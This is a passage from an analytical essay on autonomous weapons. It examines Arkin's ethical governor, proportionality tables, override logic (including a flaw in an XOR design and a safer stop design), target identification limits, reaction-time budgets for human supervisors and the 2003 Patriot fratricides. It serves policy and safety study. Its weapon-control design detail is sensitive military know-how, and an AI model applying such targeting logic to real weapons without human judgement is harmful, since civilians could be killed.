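CNAS would likewise require commanders to act on any evidence that a weapon isn't performing as expected. The last row matters on long missions because the person named in the record may have gone off duty hours earlier.

All this is useless if nobody can reach the weapon. An army could program it to hold fire unless it receives a renewal every few minutes, but an enemy could then disarm it by jamming the radio. People could also start approving frequent renewals out of habit, unless the screen shows only what has changed. Directive 3000.09 requires safeguards to keep a weapon within the intended time and area, but the people inside that area can change completely while the weapon stays within both limits.

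If the commander can't recall the weapon, his best protection is to approve a short search of a small area. Suppose groups of civilians enter the valley at random times, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one group arrives during a mission of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is about 3 per cent for twenty minutes, 18 per cent for two hours and 91 per cent for a full day. If he doubles the area and civilians are equally likely to appear anywhere in it, the chance for two hours rises to 33 per cent.

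He could also replace one two-hour mission with six of twenty minutes each and have someone check the road before every launch. Civilians would be just as likely to arrive during the two hours, but the weapon would then operate on an out-of-date estimate for an average of ten minutes instead of an hour.

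## How the constraints decide whether the weapon may fire

In Arkin's design, the ethical governor controls whether the weapon fires unless the operator intervenes. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe it as an add-on between the software that controls the weapon's behaviour and the hardware that carries out its commands. They named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe speeds. When the control software issues a command to attack, the governor either passes it on or blocks it.

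### The order of the checks

While the mission's authorisation stands, the governor repeats the same steps for every attack that the control software proposes.

1. It turns sensor readings, map data and mission orders into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks that the weapon has identified the target with enough certainty. The recognition software assigns each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a level of certainty, which must reach a threshold that someone set for that class before the mission. If it falls short, the weapon can't fire, though it could manoeuvre to get a better look.
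3. It tests every active forbidding constraint. All of them must be false. If even one is true, the governor blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible.
4. It tests the obligating constraints. At least one must be true, or the weapon carries on with its mission without firing.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target without too much other harm. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

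Missing information can prevent an attack at one step and allow one at another. If the sensors can't tell what an object is, the weapon doesn't fire. But if a clinic is missing from the map, as in the valley, the prohibition doesn't apply.

Reducing everything to true or false also discards information. Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent, and the software calculates a 91 per cent probability that a vehicle is a troop carrier and a 9 per cent probability that it is a bus with 20 passengers. If those probabilities are accurate, such attacks would kill an average of 1.8 passengers each (0.09 × 20). But because 91 per cent is above the threshold, the software records the target as identified, and the published search does not count the people inside as possible civilians. It would treat a vehicle identified with 99.9 per cent certainty the same way.

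### The funeral in the cemetery

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated aircraft that was hunting enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks along a fixed route. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the control software to propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have something to block. They expected a real weapon to have ethical limits in its control software as well as in the governor.

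In the first simulation, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. The software produces four relevant statements: the target is in the kill zone, the aircraft has identified it, it is a group of soldiers, and it is near a cemetery, which is a cultural landmark. The last statement triggers the prohibition on attacks near cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack at the third step.

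The weapon never reaches the later steps, so the result would have been the same if the enemy's commander-in-chief had been standing at the grave. An investigator needs only the rule, the map and the identification to explain the decision afterwards. It therefore matters a great deal whether an army writes a protection as a forbidding constraint or leaves it to the search, which does take the target's importance into account.

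### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

In the second simulation, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy in another kill zone. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north and a parked taxi is to the south. The governor finds no violated prohibition at the third step. At the fourth, it finds an order to engage enemy convoys, so it begins the search.

The search relies on figures like these, which Arkin and colleagues invented for the demonstration:

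| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Structural damage within | Combatant casualties within | Civilian casualties within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 0.5 ft | 1 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 10 ft | 20 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 500 ft | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft |

The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy it. At each point it tests the prohibitions again, and it rejects any point where the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building. For each remaining point, it estimates the "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with casualties, and it keeps the point with the lowest estimate.

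It finds a point from which the bomb would damage neither building, but the people in the taxi might die. No release point would eliminate the risk to civilians, and the target is important enough for the software to accept a low level of harm. The governor therefore permits the attack.

A forbidding constraint protects the hospital however valuable the target is. The apartment building escapes damage only because the convoy isn't very important. If the target had been more valuable, the same software could have allowed a bomb that damaged people's homes.

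The search also doesn't necessarily find the least harmful attack. It moves on to a less effective weapon only when the first has no acceptable release point, so once it had found one for the bomb, it would not have gone on to check the missiles. Each Hellfire has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. If the shots are independent, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. Each missile endangers civilians only within 20 feet, so the people in the taxi would probably have survived. A commander might still reasonably choose the bomb, which has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. But the laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing a weapon, and this search can skip comparing the weapons.

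### Which radius protects the hospital

Suppose the bomb lands 700 feet from the hospital. That is outside the 500-foot radius for structural damage, so the attack passes the test the simulation applied to the hospital. But it is also well inside the 2,000-foot radius for civilian casualties, so by the software's figures the bomb could kill people at the hospital even if the building stays standing.

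The test for structural damage is too weak ever to rule out this bomb by itself. Suppose the bomb can destroy a convoy anywhere within its 1,000-foot radius for combatants, and the convoy is parked at the hospital door. The aircraft could aim 600 feet away, which would put the building outside the radius for structural damage but keep the convoy well inside the 1,000-foot radius.

If the army instead required the whole hospital to lie outside the radius for civilian casualties, the bomb would have to land at least 2,000 feet from the hospital and could destroy only convoys at least 1,000 feet from it. The choice of radius therefore determines whether the aircraft may bomb a convoy near a hospital. The area inside the larger radius is 16 times the area inside the smaller one.

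Arkin and colleagues report that civilian casualties "remain low" in the convoy case. That fits the radii they use only if the hospital and the apartment building were more than 2,000 feet from the impact, or if the software assumed that people indoors were safe. They don't say which. In the second case, an officer who approved the rule "do not damage hospitals" might never discover that the software protected the building but not the patients inside.

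### The table of permitted damage

The search needs a limit on how much harm is acceptable. The prototype takes this limit from a table that compares a target's military necessity, scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high), with the expected collateral damage. Arkin and colleagues say the table's values are purely hypothetical.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
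| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The convoy had a score of 2, which permits low damage. With a score of 1, the software would have had to leave the taxi's occupants unharmed or call off the attack. Whoever entered the score therefore decided whether the attack could harm them, probably without knowing there would be a taxi. Even the designers were inconsistent about what the number meant, since they describe the necessity of the mission's targets as relatively low in one place and moderate in another.

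They also don't say how many deaths separate low damage from medium. That threshold matters more than the scores, because two armies could adopt the same table and still accept very different numbers of civilian deaths.

The bottom row, for targets with a score of 5, permits high damage without an upper limit, so "high" could mean 30 deaths or 3,000. The law prohibits excessive harm however valuable the target is, so a real table would need a maximum even in that row, above which the weapon would have to refer the decision to a commander.

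### Who answers for the settings

By the time the governor tests an attack, people have already made most of the difficult judgements. Arkin and colleagues don't assign all of them to anyone in particular, but an army could divide them like this:

| Judgement fixed in advance | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| How certain the weapon must be about each class of target | The officer who writes the mission's orders and the commander who approves them |
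| Whether the software's levels of certainty are accurate | The engineers who test the recognition software |
| The military necessity score of each target | The commander who approves the mission |
| How much damage each score permits, and where "low" ends and "medium" begins | A senior commander, with legal advice |
| The size of each weapon's damage radii | The engineers who test the weapon |
| Which radius protects which kind of building | The officer who writes the rule, with legal advice |
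| What the weapon does when information is missing | The designers for the general default, and the officer who writes the rules for any exception |

The second row is easy to overlook. A commander who sets a threshold of 90 per cent presumably expects at least nine out of ten identifications to be correct. But if only seven in ten of the objects that the software labels "90 per cent certain" are really enemy vehicles, he is accepting three times as many mistakes as he thinks, and he can't discover this by reading the rules.

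The acceptance procedure also has a gap, because it covers only constraints. The table of permitted damage and the weapon radii belong to a separate part of the software, which estimates collateral damage. The published design does not appear to require a named person to accept them, although in the convoy case they determined whether the people in the taxi might die. The simplest solution would be to treat the table like a long-term constraint, with two people approving any change, and to show the commander the relevant row before each mission.

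### Whether a table can decide proportionality

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is how to reduce the harm from an attack by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well, which military software already helps with. The hard problem is whether to attack at all. In his example, 200 children are at a school near the target, and better software might limit the deaths to 50. The software can't determine whether the military advantage is worth the lives of those 50 children. Sharkey, a roboticist who wants autonomous targeting banned, thinks an accountable commander must decide that, using experience and knowledge of the situation.

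The governor's search addresses the easy problem. The governor's table contains an answer to the hard problem, which a person supplied before anyone knew about the school. The dispute is therefore whether people can make this judgement in advance for a type of target.

The ICRC thinks the law requires a human to judge the particular context. It points out that the military advantage of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. The first air-defence radar in the valley might protect a whole enemy brigade. After the brigade withdraws, an identical radar might protect nothing, but last week's scores would still let the weapon cause the same number of civilian deaths to destroy it.

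Zając (2023), a philosopher who defends the use of autonomous weapons, proposes a more careful version of the table. He divides a proportionality judgement into three parts: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm would be excessive. He argues that software can estimate the harm because predicting the effects of an explosion is a matter of physics. Commanders would make the other two judgements for a class of target, such as tanks in one sector of the front, and revise them every few days. In effect, they would decide how many civilian deaths to accept for destroying each tank.

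Zając's critics object to setting a target's value in advance. The legal scholar Marcus Wagner writes that nobody can determine beforehand what destroying a radar at a particular moment will be worth. Louise Doswald-Beck says it is impossible to state that a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając replies that commanders don't need an exact figure. He thinks reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is almost always excessive and that killing one usually isn't. He also argues that if no judgement could remain valid for an hour, armies couldn't lawfully use torpedoes or artillery, which also take time to reach their targets.

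Zając is right that people can agree on the extreme cases, but the weapon's constraints must also cover the cases in between. He describes an American captain, under fire and with two wounded men, who fired missiles at a house that he knew contained a mother and her child. The captain had first tried other ways to drive out the people inside. If careful people disagree about that decision when they know all the facts, a number chosen days earlier can't settle it and can only ensure that the weapon acts on one army's answer.

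A low limit makes the proposal much more convincing. Zając would have the weapon count only the minimum value of destroying a tank and ignore any extra advantage that it can't recognise, such as clearing a road for an offensive. The weapon would then hold back from some attacks that a human commander could lawfully make. That is a reasonable restriction, provided that commanders don't raise the limit whenever they lose patience.

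Even a low limit applies to one attack at a time. If the aircraft meets ten convoys, each with a taxi beside it, the table could permit ten attacks and perhaps ten or more civilian deaths. No single decision would look excessive, but the commander might never have approved the total. The ICRC wants a limit on the number of strikes in one operation, which would help. The governor could also keep a running count of expected civilian deaths and stop attacks when the count reaches a maximum.

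Zając reports that Arkin has considered letting machines learn proportionality from examples of human judgements, but doubts that military lawyers and ethicists could supply enough well-decided cases. Arkin's broader answer to critics, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, is that a machine needs only to follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, in narrow situations, and that it can do this without a human's full moral abilities. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) defends this comparison, arguing that it is ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons even if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.

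That is a good standard for deciding whether to use a weapon, but it doesn't answer the objection to the table. A person makes the proportionality judgement in both cases, but a soldier at the convoy can see the taxi, and the person who wrote the table couldn't. To show that the table does better, Arkin would need to compare its decisions with those of trained officers in the same situations, including some that the table's writer hadn't expected.

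### Whether the weapon can identify its target

Both simulations begin after the aircraft has correctly identified the enemy. Arkin and colleagues say a "major assumption" of their research is that a weapon can do this accurately in war and can estimate how certain the identification is. If the funeral guests or the vehicles in the convoy were civilian, the attack could kill civilians even if every later step worked perfectly.

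In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives several reasons to expect machines to become better than soldiers at identification. They can wait when they're unsure, use sensors that people lack, and quickly combine information from many sources. He also thinks they can avoid fitting new information to what they already believe, as people under stress tend to do. He says this tendency probably contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

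He also cites a 2006 report on American troops in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. A machine wouldn't kick a prisoner out of anger, but these figures measure anger and contempt more than mistakes about who is a combatant, so they are little evidence of whether a machine would make fewer such mistakes.

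Sharkey correctly objected that the governor relies entirely on information from systems that other people had yet to build. He was wrong that it had no inference engine, since the prototype used a simple program to reason about its rules. He was also too pessimistic in 2012, when he thought that machines might gain some limited visual discrimination, in narrow conditions, within fifty years. Ordinary software can now recognise vehicles and people in video, and AI models can describe what the people are doing.

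Wood (2025) reports that critics still expect autonomous weapons to have great, perhaps insurmountable, difficulty in reliably recognising lawful targets. The difficulty depends heavily on the target. The ICRC (2026) says that a weapon that identifies a particular military submarine by its sonar signature and shape is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. One that targets utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily attack the same kind of truck full of fleeing civilians. Better cameras would help only a little, because the trucks look alike.

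People are harder still. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may move much like one about to raise it and shoot. Even a white flag can be ambiguous, since some countries treat it as a surrender and others as a request to talk. The governor's algorithm calls friendly troops to take a prisoner when a target has surrendered or is wounded, but something else must first recognise the surrender.

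Enemies also try to deceive the sensors. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other countermeasures among the reasons these weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. A weapon that passes its identification tests on a range might do much worse against an opponent who has studied how it recognises targets.

Identifying the target correctly isn't always enough. Sharkey points out that a Harpy can't distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. The governor could help if its map showed the school.

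So the assumption is fairly sound for warships and military radars, and much weaker for converted trucks and people on foot. The ICRC argues mainly from the law and from how armies use these weapons, so its paper doesn't establish how often a current system would be wrong. Arkin's recent paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doesn't settle the question either, because it presents the convoy case again with the vehicles already identified by the aircraft. Arkin and colleagues plan to score, in simulation, how well a weapon senses its targets, which would start to test the assumption.

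Arkin described distinguishing combatants from noncombatants as one of the "daunting problems remaining", and later supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. In the 2017 UNODA collection, he said ethical software of this kind was probably a decade or two away from use in battle.

For now, the governor would be most reliable where it rarely has to restrain the weapon. A weapon that hunts warships in empty sea can identify its targets well, but there will seldom be a hospital, a cemetery or a taxi near them. In a town, the prohibitions and the search could save many lives, but the weapon is much more likely to misidentify the target and pass that error to the governor.

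## Overrides that stop or permit an attack

The governor can wrongly permit an attack or wrongly block one. In the valley it permitted the strike beside a clinic that had opened in May, and it blocked an attack near another clinic that may have closed. An override lets people correct such a mistake during the mission if they notice it in time.

### The truth table

In Arkin's design, a single true-or-false value called permission-to-fire controls the weapons. The governor sets this value and the operator can reverse it. Arkin and colleagues combine the two settings with exclusive OR, or XOR, which gives "true" when exactly one of its inputs is true:

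`FinalPermission = Governor XOR Override`

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final permission | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | The governor has blocked the attack and the operator accepts that, so the weapon holds fire |
| False | True | True | The operator commands the weapon to fire against the governor's decision |
| True | False | True | An order requires the attack, no prohibition applies, and the weapon fires |
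| True | True | False | The operator cancels the governor's permission, so the weapon holds fire |

The attack on the first radar in the valley, which killed two patients, fits the third row. The operator's stop at the second radar fits the fourth. The governor's block at the third radar fits the first, because the operator's superior refused to override it. If she had agreed, the case would have fitted the second row.

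The meaning of the operator's input depends on whether the governor has permitted an attack. "True" means "stop" if it has and "fire" if it hasn't.

### Why stopping is easier than firing

A single operator can stop an attack instantly from his own console, for any reason. The screen should show him which orders he is disregarding, but he doesn't have to read them before the stop takes effect. If he is wrong to stop the attack, the usual result is a missed target, though that can still lead to deaths.

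*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls for guidelines on when a person may override a weapon's attack. Its example is an operator whose weapon has gone beyond its intended targets while the enemy's autonomous weapon keeps fighting without any such limit. Guidelines would help an operator who later has to justify stopping an attack. They should be generous, because an operator who expects to be punished for losing a target may hesitate to stop the attack.

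A firing override is much slower. If the superior had agreed to the attack on the third radar, the procedure would have gone roughly like this:

1. The screen shows each prohibition that the attack would violate, with an explanation and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can ask to see the law itself.
2. He acknowledges each violation and ticks it off.
3. He and his superior each send a coded authorisation, in the proper order. Neither message may come from the aircraft.
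4. The software logs the override and immediately notifies higher authorities.
5. When he pulls the trigger, the software warns him of any violation that it still detects. It also tells him if no order requires the attack. He has to pull the trigger again to fire.

The governor keeps checking the constraints throughout, so the last warning can include something that has changed since he ticked the boxes.

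### How a stop could become permission to fire

Suppose an engineer builds the override exactly as the truth table describes it, and it stays on until the operator switches it off. At the second radar, events could go like this:

| Time | Event | Governor | Override | Final permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 04:50:00 | The aircraft identifies the radar | True | False | True |
| 04:50:04 | The operator sees people climb down from the farm lorry and presses stop | True | True | False |
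| 04:50:30 | The software recognises the people as civilians, and the governor withdraws its permission | False | True | True |

At 04:50:30 the weapon has permission to fire even though the operator opposes the attack and the governor does not permit it. This sequence is an inference from the table by Arkin and colleagues, who don't describe it themselves, and it depends on the override staying on.

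Even with permission, a missile launches only if the control software proposes an attack. If the software proposed attacking every enemy target, as in the governor's simulations, a weapon with the override left on would spare the targets the governor permitted and fire at the ones it blocked.

The same thing could happen without any new information about civilians. The design lets an operator who stops an attack also remove the orders behind it. Once he removes the order to attack radars, the governor no longer finds an obligation, so its setting becomes false. If the override is still on, his two methods of stopping the attack cancel each other out, and the final permission becomes true.

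Other procedures in the paper could prevent this. Arkin and colleagues also describe a stop as setting the final permission to false, rather than reversing the governor's setting. They require two people and a series of acknowledgements before the weapon may fire against the governor's decision. If the software checked for those whenever the second row applied, and not only when someone pressed a button, one person's stop could never become permission to fire. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the stop was like "a big red button", which also suggests a separate control. The table was probably meant to show the result at the moment of the override, but an engineer who received only the table could easily build the fault into the weapon.

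### A stop that always wins

The safer design gives each command its own input:

`FinalPermission = (Governor OR FiringOverride) AND NOT Stop`

| Stop | Firing override | If the governor permits the attack | If the governor blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | May fire | May not fire |
| Off | On | May fire | May fire |
| On | Off | May not fire | May not fire |
| On | On | May not fire | May not fire |

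At 04:50:30 the stop is on, so the weapon can't fire whatever the governor does. A stop also blocks a firing override that two people have already approved, which is useful if a child walks into view after they send their codes.

The operator could still cause an attack by releasing the stop while the governor's setting is true. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), a proposal for weapons that act on coded keys, has a rule that would prevent this: an override cancels any unfinished action, and the weapon must then wait for a new key. In the valley, the operator would have to authorise again the attack on the second radar.

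The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that designers prevent hazardous combinations of modes, which would rule out the XOR fault. It also suggests they consider a time limit on safety-significant commands. A limit makes sense for an override that permits an attack, since the facts behind it may change within minutes, but would be dangerous for one that stops an attack, because the attack could resume when the override expired.

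A stop command also has to reach the weapon. The guide recommends separating the abort function from the AI software, and says it may need its own command path so that one fault can't disable both. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for human control over cyber weapons that gives the most weight to the ability to override. A weapon gets no marks for override if nobody can abort its operation, half marks if the abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and full marks if a designated operator can always abort. By that standard the aircraft in the valley would get half marks, because the enemy could jam its radio. Its software should also keep a stop command in force if the link fails.

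### Two people or two messages

Arkin and colleagues adapted their two-key rule from the Department of Defense's 2007 *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*. That guide called for at least two independent messages, in the proper sequence, before any weapon fired. Each message had to come from a separate action, but one authorised operator could send both. The 2021 guide keeps this approach and describes separate commands to arm and to fire.

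Requiring two actions protects against accidents, such as an elbow on a switch. Arkin and colleagues require two people for a firing override, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. This also protects against one person's anger or bad judgement.

The protection gained by requiring a superior's approval depends on the superior judging each request independently. Suppose operators make 100 mistaken requests. A superior who checks the evidence and catches nine mistakes in ten will approve ten of them, while one who trusts the operators will approve all 100. The published procedure requires the operator to acknowledge each violation but doesn't require the superior to see the list of violations. Both should see it, along with the evidence that the software is wrong.

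Two keys are also little use when the superior wants the illegal attack. In the helicopter video that Arkin's team used to test the responsibility advisor, someone instructed the pilot to kill a wounded man. If that person was the pilot's superior and the pilot was willing to obey, the two could have approved the override. A second keyholder from outside the unit, such as a duty lawyer at headquarters, would make this less likely but would take longer to reach.

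### Whether the soldier takes on all the responsibility

Arkin and colleagues believe that an override turns the weapon from an autonomous robot into "an extension of the warfighter", meaning a robot under a person's direct authority, especially in its use of lethal force. The people who ordered the override must then accept all responsibility for their actions.

This argument is convincing for the decision to attack. The governor had blocked the attack and the screen had listed the reasons, so the operator can't say that the software chose the target or that nobody warned him about the clinic. His acknowledgement is also better evidence than the boxes he ticked before launch, because it concerns one known target at a known time.

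It is less convincing for everything that happens afterwards. Suppose the clinic really is empty, but a guidance fault sends the missile into a farmhouse. The operator and his superior took over the decision to fire, but they still relied on engineers for the guidance system, and neither could have detected the fault.

Arkin's own survey found that respondents divided responsibility in much the same way. The 2007 online survey asked who would be responsible if a robot made a lethal mistake, and Moshkina and Arkin analysed 430 people's answers in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. The respondents were volunteers, and more than half had robotics research experience, so they don't represent the public.

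| Share who held each party significantly or very significantly responsible | Robot as an extension of a soldier | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier in control | 89% | Not asked |
| Higher-level military authorities | 68% | 77% |
| Politicians | 48% | 58% |
| Robot's designer | About 40% | 71% |
| The robot itself | 18% | 41% |

Respondents held the soldier mainly responsible and assigned less responsibility to the designer when the soldier had direct control, but most still blamed higher command as well. These opinions can't settle who is actually to blame, but they give little support to the idea that an override transfers all responsibility to the people who use it.

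The XOR design also leaves no one responsible for choosing the weapon and release point when an operator overrides a prohibition. The governor searches for a combination that would limit the harm only if no prohibition blocks the attack. If the override simply reverses the final permission, the aircraft could drop a 500-pound bomb when a missile would have been enough, and the operator might not realise that he had accepted this.

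Switching off only the disputed prohibition would be better, because the governor could still run all its other checks. The design already allows operators to remove individual constraints. If the army used only this method, the formula would simplify to `Governor AND NOT Stop`.

### The case for a firing override

Arkin and colleagues take their main argument from Walzer, who describes four attitudes to the laws of war. An army may ignore the laws whenever breaking them seems useful, or let them erode because its cause seems so urgent that the enemy's rights count for less. It may also obey them whatever the consequences, or obey them except in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues want the machine always to obey the laws and would let only humans make the exception.

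Walzer thinks victims keep their rights even when a soldier or statesman overrides those rights in a catastrophe, so whoever gives the order does them a real wrong and has to bear the guilt. On this view, the acknowledgement on the operator's screen records that he knew about the wrong but doesn't excuse him.

The argument supports a much narrower power than the two-key rule creates. An operator and his immediate superior will seldom know from looking at a single target whether their country faces a catastrophe that only an illegal attack can prevent. Arkin and colleagues say that the decision belongs to a "commander or statesman", but their procedure can give it to two fairly junior people. Real emergencies will also conflict with the law less often than they seem to, because proportionality allows more incidental harm in an attack that would save a city than in one that would destroy an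 ordinary radar.

A more practical argument is that the machine may be wrong. If the clinic by the third radar did close in May, the governor protected an empty building and left the radar able to threaten friendly pilots.

But a robot may also have information that people lack. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot refuses because its sensors detect many children through the walls. Lin and colleagues do not settle whether the robot or the officer should prevail, or who would be responsible for what followed the refusal.

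The answer should depend on who has better evidence about the disputed fact. The operator in the valley has heard something about the clinic that the map doesn't show, and someone can check it. The commander outside the house knows only that insurgents use the house, which doesn't contradict what the sensors have found. He should have to show that the sensors are wrong, for example with a view from another camera.

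### The case for leaving it out

Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using overrides that permit firing, and say it may be wise to omit them so that operators have no opportunity to violate the laws of war. The weapon could then "only err on the side of not firing".

That last claim is too strong. The strike that killed the two patients in the valley involved no override. Leaving out the firing override would prevent people from forcing an unlawful attack through the governor, but it would not stop attacks that the governor wrongly permits.

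According to Lin and colleagues, a substantial argument for military robots is that well-programmed ones would refuse immoral orders. An army loses much of that advantage if two people can override the refusal. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, 59 per cent of respondents agreed that a robot could refuse an unethical order, while 25 per cent disagreed, most of them strongly.

A commander who can't override an autonomous weapon may still have other weapons, such as an aircraft with a pilot. This weakens the case for an override, because he would need it less in an emergency, and also the case against it, because a determined commander could commit the same crime with another weapon. But he would then have to persuade a pilot, who might refuse.

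The 2021 American guide is unclear on whether an operator may override the system to make it fire. Its definition of valid commands excludes those that violate the system's predefined rules, which seems to rule out such an override. But it also recommends that operators be able to take manual control where appropriate and feasible.

### Overriding an order and overriding the law

Much of the dispute comes from treating every blocked attack alike. The governor may have blocked an attack for any of these reasons:

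| Reason for the block | Example | Who could properly set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| A mission rule is stricter than the law | A clinic is 200 metres from the radar, but a small missile wouldn't harm it | The authority that issued the rule, or an officer it has chosen |
| The software has a fact wrong | The clinic has closed | Someone with evidence, and a second person who has checked it |
| No order covers the target | The aircraft finds an ammunition lorry, but its orders cover only radars | The officer who writes the mission's orders and the commander who approves them |
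| The law forbids the attack | The clinic is full of patients, and the harm would be excessive | Nobody |

The operator's immediate superior often lacks the authority to waive a mission rule, because commanders may not loosen the rules they receive. If a higher headquarters set the 300-metre margin, the superior would need its permission to waive it, even for a lawful attack. Headquarters could save time by stating in advance which rules a local commander may waive.

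An army should not build in an override that permits an attack the law forbids. Two signatures can't make such an attack lawful, and an order won't necessarily protect the people who carry it out from prosecution. A government that accepted Walzer's exception could keep the decision for itself and use another weapon.

This arrangement needs accurate labels. The prototype labelled its stricter rule about cultural property "Laws of war", which would prevent anyone from waiving a margin that a commander was entitled to change. Labelling a legal protection as an order would be worse, because a commander could then waive it.

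The reason for the block should also determine who receives the report. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped the message to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. It might, but the lawyers can't approve or refuse the attack, and the message may reach them after the missile has hit. Arkin and colleagues don't name the international authorities that would also receive the message, or explain how an army would share secret rules with them. An army is more likely to accept outside reporting if it covers only possible violations of the law, and reports of waived mission rules go to the headquarters that wrote those rules.

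The record should also include stops and refused requests, though not as accusations against the operators. If three operators in a week ask to attack near the same closed clinic, someone should check that the map is correct. If several operators stop attacks because of farm lorries, the rules probably need to cover those vehicles.

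## Whether a supervisor can intervene in time

A stop command that overrides every other command in the software is useless if it reaches the weapon after the missile has hit. At the second radar in the valley, the operator pressed stop four seconds after the aircraft identified its target. He reacted that quickly only because he was already watching the video when the farm lorry pulled up.

To stop an attack, a supervisor needs a working link that brings him information and carries his command back, and enough time to use it. The information has to be correct, since he has no reason to intervene if his screen shows a friendly jet as an enemy missile. He also has to be paying attention and have both the authority and the willingness to stop the attack.

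If each of these five conditions holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). But they often fail together. An enemy who jams the link, for example, also degrades the operator's picture of the situation and uses up the operator's time.

Many of these conditions depend on decisions made long before the operator starts supervising the weapon. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American AI policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once an army fields a weapon. That is mostly right, although an army can still change its training, staffing and orders.

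### A time budget

Suppose, using invented figures, that the aircraft shows the operator a target, in this case a radar, and fires a missile eight seconds later. The missile takes another 12 seconds to arrive. The operator can command it to steer away until four seconds before impact, which is 16 seconds after the target appears. Some people walk up to the radar just as the aircraft shows it to the operator.

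| Step | Operator watching only this aircraft | Operator watching several aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The video reaches the screen | 1 second | 1 second |
| He notices the people | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| He understands that they are civilians in danger | 6 seconds | 10 seconds |
| He decides and presses stop | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| The command reaches the weapon and takes effect | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
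| Total | 14 seconds | 29 seconds |

The first operator is too late to prevent the launch but can still divert the missile, with two seconds to spare. The second operator's command takes effect nine seconds after impact. If the missile doesn't accept commands in flight, both operators are too late.

A faster data link would hardly help the second operator, because transmission takes only three of his 29 seconds. The army could make the aircraft wait longer before firing, but the wait would have to grow from eight seconds to more than 29 for him to prevent the launch. An enemy crew could switch off its radar in that time, so the army would lose some targets. Reaction times also vary, so an operator whose typical time equals the deadline will be late about half the time.

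The ICRC argues that when a weapon attacks too fast for anyone to intervene, and the attacker could feasibly use a slower one that allows intervention, the legal duty to take precautions may require the attacker to do so.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the crew stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements. Nine were against Iraqi missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

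In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost everything at that altitude would have been hostile, and commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted large risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that its automatic mode gave crews few points at which they could influence an engagement. Raytheon, the manufacturer, has described Patriot as having a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

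The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying directly towards them. Their system sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

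The crew had the authority to hold fire and some time to think. The investigators believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But nothing on the screen gave them a reason to wait, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

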